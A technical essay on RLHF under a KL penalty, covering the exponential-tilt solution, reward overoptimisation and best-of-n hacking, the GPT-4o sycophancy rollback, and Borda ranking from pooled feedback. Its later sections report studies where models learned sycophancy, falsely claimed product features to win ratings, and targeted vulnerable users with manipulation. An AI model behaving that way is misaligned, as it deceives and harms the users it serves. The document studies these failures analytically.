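# Aligning language models with individual user utility under a KL penalty

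## The KL-penalised objective and what it gives an individual user

A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and sampling from them. Developers first train it to predict a large body of text, then train it on example conversations so that it learns to follow instructions. After that, they usually train it on human judgments about which of two responses is better, a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

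In this last stage, developers first fit a scoring function, the reward model, to the human judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score well, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Most RLHF implementations use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as the penalty, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

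The person who uses the model may have tastes unlike the average annotator's and may dislike habits the starting model already had. At least in the idealised case, we can say fairly exactly how well the procedure serves such a person. Most of the later disputes are about which part of the idealisation fails.

### Policies, rewards and the penalty

A *policy* is the probability distribution that a language model places on responses to a prompt. The *base policy*, also called the reference policy, is the model's policy before preference tuning. For a fixed prompt, p(y) is the base policy's probability of response y, and π(y) is that of any other policy. A user's *utility* u(y) is a number measuring how good response y is for that user. The user's expected utility, U(π) = Σ π(y)u(y), is the average of u(y) over responses drawn from π.

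Nobody observes utilities directly. Developers can collect comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model connects the two. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another a logistic function of the difference in utility:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ[u(y) − u(y′)]))

The number κ is the user's choice sharpness, or how reliably they pick the response they value more. At κ = 1, a user who values y one unit more than the alternative picks it about 73% of the time, and about 95% of the time if the difference is three units. Developers fit a reward model r by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−[r(winner) − r(loser)])) over all recorded comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this loss as standard.

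The fit determines only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, because adding a constant to the reward of every response changes neither the predicted choices nor the policy trained on that reward. The loss also doesn't include κ, so the fitted reward absorbs it, and even unlimited comparisons from a single user would recover κu rather than u. A person who chooses erratically therefore gets a flatter reward than a careful chooser with the same utilities, and their tuned model shifts less toward the responses they prefer.

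In practice, the comparisons come from many annotators, and the fit treats their disagreements as noise around one shared scale. The judgments may also have little connection to the people who will use the model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for this kind of training, uses a publicly available reward model to generate all the rewards in its RLHF stage, with no new human labels. For now, we make the much more generous assumption that every user has a private reward model that exactly equals their utility.

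The policy then has to maximise

R(π) − β · KL(π‖p)

where R(π) = Σ π(y)r(y) is the expected reward and KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/p(y)] is the drift. Drift is zero when the two policies agree, and natural logarithms give it in nats. For a sense of scale, a policy that only ever gives responses from a set to which the base policy assigned a total probability of one tenth has a drift of at least log 10, about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β is the price of a nat in units of reward. Its inverse, 1/β, is the reward strength: the larger it is, the further the reward can move the policy. (Notation varies between papers, and the β of Halpern and colleagues is 1/β here.)

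Developers have practical reasons to accept this trade-off. Lambert describes models that, under optimisation, repeated text, switched languages or gave reasoning that could be followed but answers that were badly wrong. A reward model also only estimates the quality of responses, so a policy that strays far enough from the reference model can raise its score while the quality of its responses falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

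### The exponential tilt

The objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution by

q(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ p(y)exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the *exponential tilt* of the base policy. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log[q(y)/p(y)] + β log Z. Substitute that for r in the objective, and the base probabilities cancel:

R(π) − β · KL(π‖p) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖q)

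The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is q. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that training under the penalty amounts to matching a target distribution that the objective has already fixed. Different algorithms approach the same target. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does so without a separate reward model, while inference-time alignment uses a reward to steer generation without changing the model's weights.

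What the tilt does to a pair of responses is easiest to see in their odds, because Z drops out:

q(y)/q(y′) = [p(y)/p(y′)] · exp([r(y) − r(y′)]/β)

The optimal policy's odds between two responses are the base model's odds multiplied by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. If the rewards are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the base odds survive at every value of β, a case GX-Chen and colleagues stress. For a user, this means that any habit of the base model on which the reward is neutral will stay, however weak the penalty. Responses with zero probability under the base model also keep zero probability. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that if rewards lie between −B and B, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(2B/β).

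### Two users with opposite tastes

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a base policy has two possible answers to a political question. It gives A, which leans left, with probability 0.9, and B, which is neutral, with probability 0.1. The user prefers B by one unit of utility, and β = 1. We can add a second user who prefers A by one unit. Each user has a perfect personal reward model and a separate policy tied to the shared base. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies this arrangement in general form.

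Tuning multiplies the odds of each user's preferred answer by e, about 2.72. For the user who likes A, the odds rise from 9:1 to about 24.5:1, and the preferred answer appears 96% of the time. For the user who likes B, they rise from 1:9 to about 1:3.3, and the preferred answer appears 23% of the time. Both users have equally strong preferences, equally good reward models and the same penalty.

The penalty is no harsher on the user who likes B. That user gains 13 percentage points from tuning, compared with 6 for the other, and their tuned policy moves almost three times as far from the base model. They still get their preferred answer less often because the base model favours A. At β = 1, this initial bias is equivalent to log 9, or about 2.2, units of utility for A, while the user's preference for B is worth only one unit. If the base model had favoured neither answer, both users would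 have received their preferred one 73% of the time.

A weaker penalty helps the user who likes B, but the drift rises quickly. The figures below follow from the formula for the tilt and the fact that its drift equals R(q)/β − log Z.

| User | Reward strength 1/β | Chance of preferred answer | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes A | 1 | 96% | 0.03 |
| Likes B | 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| Likes B | 2.2 | 50% | 0.51 |
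| Likes B | 3 | 69% | 1.00 |
| Likes B | 5.4 | 96% | 2.05 |

To serve the user who likes B as well as the other user, the model has to drift nearly eighty times as far.

### At equal drift, nothing beats the tilt

Wang and colleagues conclude, roughly, from the 23% that a user's true utility is the wrong thing to optimise. When they replace the true reward difference of 1 with a difference of 3, the neutral answer appears 69% of the time. Expected utility rises from 1.23 to 1.69 on their scale, where the two answers are worth 1 and 2. The arithmetic is right, but the new reward also increases the drift from 0.07 nats to 1.00. With only two responses, tripling the reward difference has exactly the same effect on the policy as cutting β to a third, so they are comparing a policy allowed little drift with one allowed much more.

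Hold the drift equal and the conclusion changes. Let q be the tilt of the true utility, so that r = u, and let π be any policy that drifts no further than q does. Write out the identity from the derivation above once for q and once for π, and subtract:

U(q) − U(π) = β[KL(q‖p) − KL(π‖p)] + β · KL(π‖q)

The bracket is non-negative because π drifts no further than q. The last term is also non-negative, and is zero only if π and q are the same policy. So every other policy within that drift has lower expected utility than q. The proof makes no assumption about the number of responses or the form of the base policy.

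Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove the same result for a hard cap on KL instead of a penalty. The unique best policy under the cap is a tilt, with the reward strength set so that the drift just reaches the cap. Recent work such as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) still starts from this formulation. Yang and colleagues also prove a converse. Any policy that respects the cap and comes within ε of the best expected reward must lie within ε/β of the tilt in KL, so no very different policy does about as well for the same drift. The argument extends to averages over prompts. If β is the same for every prompt, moving drift from one prompt to another cannot raise average utility at the same average drift.

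The assumption that training reaches q is questionable. Real algorithms only approximate q, sometimes badly, and a method that misses it may well benefit from a different reward for reasons unrelated to the objective. This makes experiments harder to interpret but doesn't affect the mathematics.

### Three gaps

If the optimum itself is "suboptimal" for some user, then, the word has to mean one of three things (or a mixture of them).

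The reward used in tuning may differ from this user's utility, a mismatch we call the *proxy gap*. The tuned model is then the best possible tilt of the base policy toward that reward, rather than toward the user's utility. Pooling can cause this mismatch even when every annotator is sincere. If the two users above contribute equally many comparisons of A with B, their choices cancel, the fitted reward is the same for both answers, and tuning leaves the base policy unchanged. The user who likes B still gets it 10% of the time. Ordinary errors in the reward model also cause a proxy gap, and they affect every user.

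The reward may be right for this user but the amount of drift wrong, which is the *allowance gap*. This gap accounts for the whole difference between 23% and 69% in the example of Wang and colleagues. That example gives no reason to avoid a weaker penalty for everyone. At a reward strength of 5.4, the user who likes A would get it more than 99.9% of the time, with a drift of only 0.10 nats. In practice, however, reward models have errors, which a weak penalty amplifies, and prompts have many acceptable answers. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a very low β leaves in effect a single response, because linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

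Finally, KL may be the wrong measure of harmful drift, a problem we call the *measure gap*. KL depends only on probabilities. Raising the probability of B to 96% for the user who likes B gives a KL of 2.05 nats, whether B is a politically neutral answer or gibberish that the base model produced just as often. For a user who wanted the neutral answer, most of that drift is harmless.

The evidence on how well KL tracks harm in real models is mixed. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained models on a new task and measured how much performance they lost on old ones. In a toy setting, they trained a small network to tell odd digits from even and tested how much it remembered about images of clothing. A quadratic curve in KL accounted for nearly all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The fit was looser (R² = 0.71) for a 3-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics,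 science questions or tool use. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and datasets, which in a linear fit would account for about a quarter of the variation. They also found that a larger KL did not always go with more forgetting.

Both teams also computed KL(p‖π), an average over the base model's responses, while the penalty is KL(π‖p), an average over the tuned model's, and the order matters. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves, in a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour, that training on new data alone with the target distribution first in the KL drives the weight on the old behaviour to zero. If the learner's distribution comes first and the target includes the old behaviour, the old behaviour keeps its weight.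 KL seems to be a usable but rough measure of lost ability, which is only one of the ways drift can hurt a user.

A small KL divergence from the base model does not guarantee safety. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty and give no more utility than the base model. The reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, so the result is a concern for future reward sources more than for those models.

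Some researchers would change the measure. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) analyses a broad family of penalties that includes KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that by focusing on one form of KL, the field has neglected others that might prevent the loss of diversity and old skills. These alternatives trade off probabilities differently, but every penalty in the family still depends only on the two distributions, so the point about gibberish applies to all of them.

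### Measuring drift and helpfulness

Summing over all possible responses is infeasible outside toy examples, so researchers estimate drift from samples. They let the tuned model write a response, take the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability and the base model's for each token, add these up, and average the totals over many responses. This works well enough for reporting drift, but using it in training is harder. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common estimators, each of which can enter either the reward or the training loss. All four combinations estimate KL correctly on average, but only one also gives training updates that are correct on average. The version popularised by GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, gives updates that are wrong on average, and it does not optimise the objective stated above.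 Another combination has an expected update of zero, so it imposes no penalty, whatever β the developer sets. The value of β in a training script is therefore weak evidence about drift, and a measured KL is much better.

Researchers often plot expected reward against KL for a range of settings. The equal-drift proof shows that no method can rise above the curve formed by the exact tilts. If a method appears to, either the plotted reward is not the one used in the tilt, or an estimate is wrong.

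Helpfulness is harder to measure, because utility can't be observed directly and every available metric is a proxy. Wang and colleagues report the usual metrics, which are average reward, diversity and coherence. Average reward comes from a reward model, often the same one used for steering, in which case it can't reveal that model's errors. Diversity measures how rarely a text repeats word sequences, and coherence measures the similarity between embeddings of the prompt and the response. These last two metrics can detect repetitive or off-topic text, but a fluent, relevant reply scores well on both even if the user dislikes it.

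The remaining measure is a judged win rate. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 score pairs of responses to 300 prompts, in random order, from 1 to 10 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and counted how often their method won or tied. Since ties count in a method's favour, one that equals its rival scores above 50%. But the measure reflects differences that average reward misses. When Wang and colleagues raised the reward strength of one existing steering method, its average reward went up while its win-tie rate against the untuned model fell below 40%.

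However, a judge of this kind applies general standards and has no access to a particular person's tastes. If GPT-4 rated answer A higher than answer B, a model would score worse as it got better at giving B to a user who likes B.

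## Why the penalty exists: reward hacking and the GPT-4o episode

If a user had a perfect personal reward model and cared only about expected utility, the best penalty would be none at all. To see why, write s for the reward strength 1/β and let it grow. The tilt's probability for response y changes at the rate q(y)[r(y) − R(q)], so the user's expected utility changes at the rate

dU/ds = Σ q(y)[r(y) − R(q)]u(y) = Cov(u, r)

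where the covariance runs over the tuned model's own responses. When r = u it is a variance, which is never negative, so extra strength never hurts. But a learned reward and the user's utility may go together among the base model's responses and part company among the high-scoring responses that a strongly tuned model prefers. Once the covariance turns negative, further optimisation is reward hacking, and the penalty exists largely to stop the policy before it gets that far.

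### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced how the true reward rises and then falls as a language model is optimised against a proxy. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true or "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

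The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold gain:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n sampling means drawing n responses from the base model and keeping the one with the highest score. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at a drift of a²/4b² nats and returns to zero at a²/b², so a developer who allows four times the ideal drift loses the entire gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

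Gao and colleagues also found that, in reinforcement learning, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted, whether a penalty had limited the drift or training had stopped early. At a given drift, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The problem also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Longer responses often win such comparisons undeservedly, but correcting for length did not stop the decline in win rates and may have made it worse.

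The safe amount of drift should depend on how much preference data the reward model was trained on, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that drifts K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The preference data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. If a fraction f of all responses suits a given prompt, this limits the gain to σ√(2 log(1 + 2fM)). The lower of the two limits applies, so drift is useful up to roughly log(fM) nats, and going further risks optimising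 the reward model's mistakes.

They tested how the height of the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is less certain than the finding that returns to data diminish very fast. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

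This matters for anyone hoping to give each user a private reward model. Suppose a user supplies 300 comparisons and one response in a hundred suits a given prompt. The rule then allows about log 3, or 1.1 nats. The user who likes B in the earlier example needed 2.05 nats to get B as reliably as the other user got A. (The rule describes large datasets, so at this size it is only a rough guide.)

### Best-of-n and the turning point

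In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) ask exactly when true quality starts to fall. They focus on inference-time methods that use the reward to choose among sampled responses, which makes the mathematics tractable.

Replace each response's proxy score with its percentile u among the base model's responses. The winner of a best-of-n draw then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near u = 1 as n grows. Let g(u) be the true quality of responses at percentile u. Integrating by parts, the average true quality G(n) of the winner changes with n at the rate

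G′(n) = ∫ g′(u) · uⁿ · log(1/u) du

Increasing n helps where true quality rises with the proxy's ranking and hurts where it falls, with each part of the ranking weighted by uⁿ·log(1/u). That weight peaks at the 37th percentile for n = 1, the 90th for n = 10 and the 99th for n = 100. When n is small, the effect depends mostly on the middle of the ranking, where a decent reward model puts most responses in the right order. As n grows, the effect comes to depend almost entirely on the extreme top, where a high score is more likely to be an overestimate. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the item.

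The winner's curse alone can't explain why true quality falls. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. True quality falls only if the proxy's errors are worse at the top of the ranking than elsewhere.

Khalaf and colleagues construct a toy case of this kind, in which true quality is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Quality rises until the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the 100th. The figures below follow from their formulas, with quality scaled to a maximum of 1.

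| Candidates n | Average proxy percentile | Average true quality | Drift (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 92 | 0.68 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 99 | 0.32 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 | 99.9 | 0.03 | 5.91 |

By n = 1,000 the selected response is far worse than an unselected one, and its proxy score is nearly perfect.

Their main theorem states that for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality changes direction at most once as optimization increases. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose quality is 1 between the 30th and 90th percentiles, 0.9 in the top tenth of a percent, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality rises from 0.60 at n = 1 to 0.72 at n = 2, falls to about 0.05 near n = 50, and rises again to 0.89 by n = 5,000, so it changes direction twice. The theorem holds if g changes direction at most once, which may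 be true of many reward models, but a developer would have to check.

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a method for choosing the strength of selection. The developer collects a set of responses with both proxy scores and trusted scores, perhaps from a stronger model that is too expensive to run every time. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves numerically for the n at which G′(n) = 0. It also tunes soft best-of-n, which samples n candidates and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(s × score). In this case, it finds the s at which the covariance between true quality and proxy score within the set of candidates averages zero, which is the condition from the start of the section in another setting. A third variant, best-of-Poisson, randomises n, and for uniformly distributed scores its drift is within 0.007 nats of that of the exact tilt with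 the same expected score. Their findings about selection therefore carry over fairly directly to the policy RLHF aims at.

The first set of experiments used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, with the proxy's ranking deliberately reversed at the top. Even with only the top 5% reversed, well-tuned soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50. In the second set, the proxies' errors arose from training. Small proxies were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels corrupted, and then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Hacking was more pronounced with noisy labels and with less data. In some runs the true reward fell from the first extra candidate, so the best policy was the base model itself.

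Tuning the optimisation strength on a general gold reward finds the point beyond which more optimisation lowers utility for the average rater, but this point may be different for an individual user. If the reward favours response A, its covariance with the utility of a user who prefers B is negative from the outset, so the best optimisation strength for that user is zero.

### Temper and tilt

HedgeTune adjusts how strongly to follow the reward and takes the base model as given. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, adjust both, sampling from

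q(y) ∝ p(y)^α · exp(s·r(y))

(Their β is s here.) The exponent α works as an inverse temperature on the base model. At α = 1 the formula gives the usual tilt, larger values concentrate probability on the base model's most likely responses, and at α = 0 the base model's probabilities have no influence. The strength s can be negative, which makes low-scoring responses more likely. For the user who likes B, with s = 1, reducing α from 1 to 0.5 cuts the base odds against B from 9:1 to 3:1, and B appears 48% of the time instead of 23%.

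The same formula extends to any number of language models and reward models, each with its own weight. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP). To set the weights, they take a small set of prompts with trusted scores, sample candidate responses, and adjust the weights by gradient ascent until the average trusted score stops improving. The weights then stay fixed, and the system needs no more trusted scores.

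Their first test used multiple-choice science questions about text and images. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answered 63.4% correctly when sampled and 66.1% when it always gave its most probable answer. They paired it with an artificial reward whose accuracy they could set, calibrated α and s on 200 questions, and tested on the remaining 4,041. The combination generally beat both the model and the reward on their own. With a very accurate reward, calibration pushed α close to zero. When the reward was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, s became negative, because a reward that reliably picks wrong answers helps to rule them out. With α fixed at 1 and s kept at or above zero, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune, calibration in that range set s to zero, so the reward had no effect.

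In a second test, they pooled four small language models on school mathematics problems, again calibrating on 200 examples. When Gemma 3 1B (43.7% correct alone) generated the answers, calibration gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5-mini (81.5% alone). When Phi-3.5-mini generated the answers, no method improved much on it. Much of the benefit seems to come from identifying the most reliable judge.

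Both tests can be scored against correct answers, which questions of taste don't have. To calibrate for one user, the 200 trusted scores would have to come from that user, and any systematic error in them would carry over into the calibration. Calibration also doesn't penalize drift, as α = 0 shows. The easiest way to collect such scores is through the feedback buttons people press while they chat.

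### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried to please people by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

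The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory and fresher data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers.

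In terms of the tilt, adding a click-based reward with weight w multiplies the odds of a response by exp(wΔ/β), where Δ is its advantage in predicted clicks. A small but consistent advantage for flattery is enough to shift behaviour across many conversations. OpenAI's account gives neither the weights nor the drift, so it is impossible to work out from it how large the shift was in this case. The account also leaves open whether the click signal alone would have caused the damage.

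Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a poor check on this reward because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those clicks produces more flattery, and a test that counts clicks then shows an improvement.

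In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalisation, arguing that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. It later committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good.

### Approval and utility

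A click records how someone feels on reading a response, but much of the response's value depends on what the person does next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) explain in *RLHS* that right after a conversation, a rater can only report the outcome they expect, based on beliefs the response helped to form. A model can therefore earn a better rating by giving a better answer or by making the user too optimistic, and the rating does not show which it did. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) raises a similar concern about RLHF in general, because it collects judgments at the moment of interaction and so favours whatever wins immediate approval.

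In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader, which matched human labels about 92% of the time, to measure how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, all public datasets of human preferences. Much of it came from cases where agreeing was right, such as when the user made an accurate factual claim. This is a weaker preference for agreement than the usual account of sycophancy would predict. But when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare models and vote, and was slightly negative in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement seems to depend heavily on who is judging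 and what they think they have been asked to do.

The same team found that training a small model on rubrics chosen to stress values such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points, compared with rubrics that played those values down. Putting a matching user profile just before the question, with no training, raised it by 7 points on average across 14 models. This increase in sycophancy is a drawback of personalisation, which is otherwise an obvious remedy for a reward pooled over people who disagree.

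*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to train on reactions from users of its live Meta AI chatbot. The team fitted a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, or Love reaction. Users gave one to only about 0.1% of messages, often to close a conversation warmly. The team added this prediction to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety, kept a KL penalty, and tested each resulting model with at least a million prompts. A small weight on the new reward raised Love reactions by 9.7%, and tripling the weight raised them by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further at the larger weight. The models became bubblier, and under strong optimisation they began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", presumably because goodbyes attract hearts.

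Han and colleagues defend the signal by arguing that it predicts whether people come back. A 10-point higher share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of remaining active in the second week. Retention at least reflects behavior over a longer period than a click does, but people also return to things that don't benefit them.

Neither measure shows whether users ended up better off. Liang and colleagues could check this because they simulated the users. A chatbot advised a customer, played by a larger language model, on which of three products to buy. Utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the best price. When they trained the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have done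 better to buy nothing. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. When they trained it on ratings given after the simulated customer saw the outcome of the purchase, utility and satisfaction both rose. They also report better outcomes and higher satisfaction with this method in a study with human participants.

An earlier simulation suggests that averages can hide the worst cases. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained models on simulated user feedback and found that they reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

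### How much protection KL gives

A low KL limits how much tuning can change a user's expected utility. If utility ranges over an interval of width W, Pinsker's inequality limits the change to W·√(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, tuning can't shift the average by more than a tenth of the range. The limit applies equally to gains and losses. It weakens quickly as KL grows, and at 2 nats it equals the full range, so it no longer rules out any change.

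But a policy can be safe without a low KL, as in the earlier example of harmless drift toward the neutral answer B. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. They found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and advise against using KL to compare methods.

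Staying close to the original model isn't sufficient either, because a change that is small on average can do a lot of damage to a few users. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable send 2% of the prompts. If tuning raises the probability of a manipulative reply from 1% to 99% on their prompts and changes nothing for anyone else, the drift is 4.5 nats on those prompts but only 0.09 nats averaged over all prompts. That average is close to the 0.07 nats of drift from the harmless nudge toward B at β = 1 in the two-user example.

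Staying near the base model also helps only if the base model is sound. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open model families, using three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These models learned from public preference datasets rather than live user feedback, so the result doesn't rule out the signal OpenAI added as a cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. But it does mean that the model the KL penalty usually anchors to can already be sycophantic, in which case a strong penalty helps preserve that sycophancy.

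Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimisation when the preference data covers only some of the possible responses. They propose replacing it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which depends on the average of π(y)/p(y) over the tuned model's responses. The two penalties differ most for rare responses. Raising B from 10% to 96% gives a KL of 2.05 nats and an average ratio of about 9. Raising a one-in-a-million response to 10% gives a KL of only about 1.06 nats but an average ratio of about 10,000. Because the base model almost never produces such a response, comparisons sampled from that model will hardly ever include it, and its estimated reward is close to a guess. In that sense the chi-squared penalty is strictest where the reward estimates are least reliable. The drawback is that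 it also penalises rare responses more heavily than KL does when a user really wants one.

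## One reward model for many users: how far average utility can fall

The errors in the previous section came from too little data or from feedback that measured the wrong thing. Pooling users' feedback adds an error that more data can't remove. When users disagree, the reward model that RLHF fits to their combined feedback can rank responses wrongly even by the modest standard of average utility, which is each user's expected utility averaged over all users.

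### A pooled reward ranks by Borda score

Suppose that for some prompt, developers repeatedly draw two responses independently from a distribution μ and ask a random user which is better. Write P(y beats z) for the probability that the user picks y. With unlimited data, and a reward model that can give each response any score it likes, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to every r(y) is zero. That condition is

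Σ μ(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ μ(z) · P(y beats z)

where both sums run over z and σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function. The right-hand side is the chance that y beats a random draw from μ. This is the *Borda score* of y, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and it is the same function for every response. So a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues, who give this proof, trace the identity back to Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929. DPO ranks responses in the same way, since it fits the same loss.

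If all users agree, the Borda ranking is also the utility ranking. If they disagree, the two can differ, because a win rate mainly reflects how many people prefer a response, and only weakly how strongly they prefer it. At κ = 1, doubling a user's preference from three units to six raises their chance of picking the better response by less than five percentage points.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example about the length of summaries, with three equally common types of user:

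| Utility of a summary | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but a medium summary beats a long one 50.3% of the time. Types B and C each choose the medium summary with probability 73%. Type A has a much stronger preference against it, but that counts for at most one vote per comparison. The same is true against a short summary. Medium therefore has the highest Borda score, and a strongly tuned model would write medium-length summaries for everyone.

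Borda scores also depend on μ, which is unrelated to users' preferences. In another of their examples, three responses have average utilities of 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third makes up 2% of the draws from μ, the fitted reward model correctly ranks the second response first, but at 4% it puts the first response on top. To see how common this is, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing μ could reorder the answers to 306 of the questions and change the top answer for 136. In half of those 306 cases, moving less than about 23% of the probability in μ was enough to change the order. The order was stable for the other 80% of questions.

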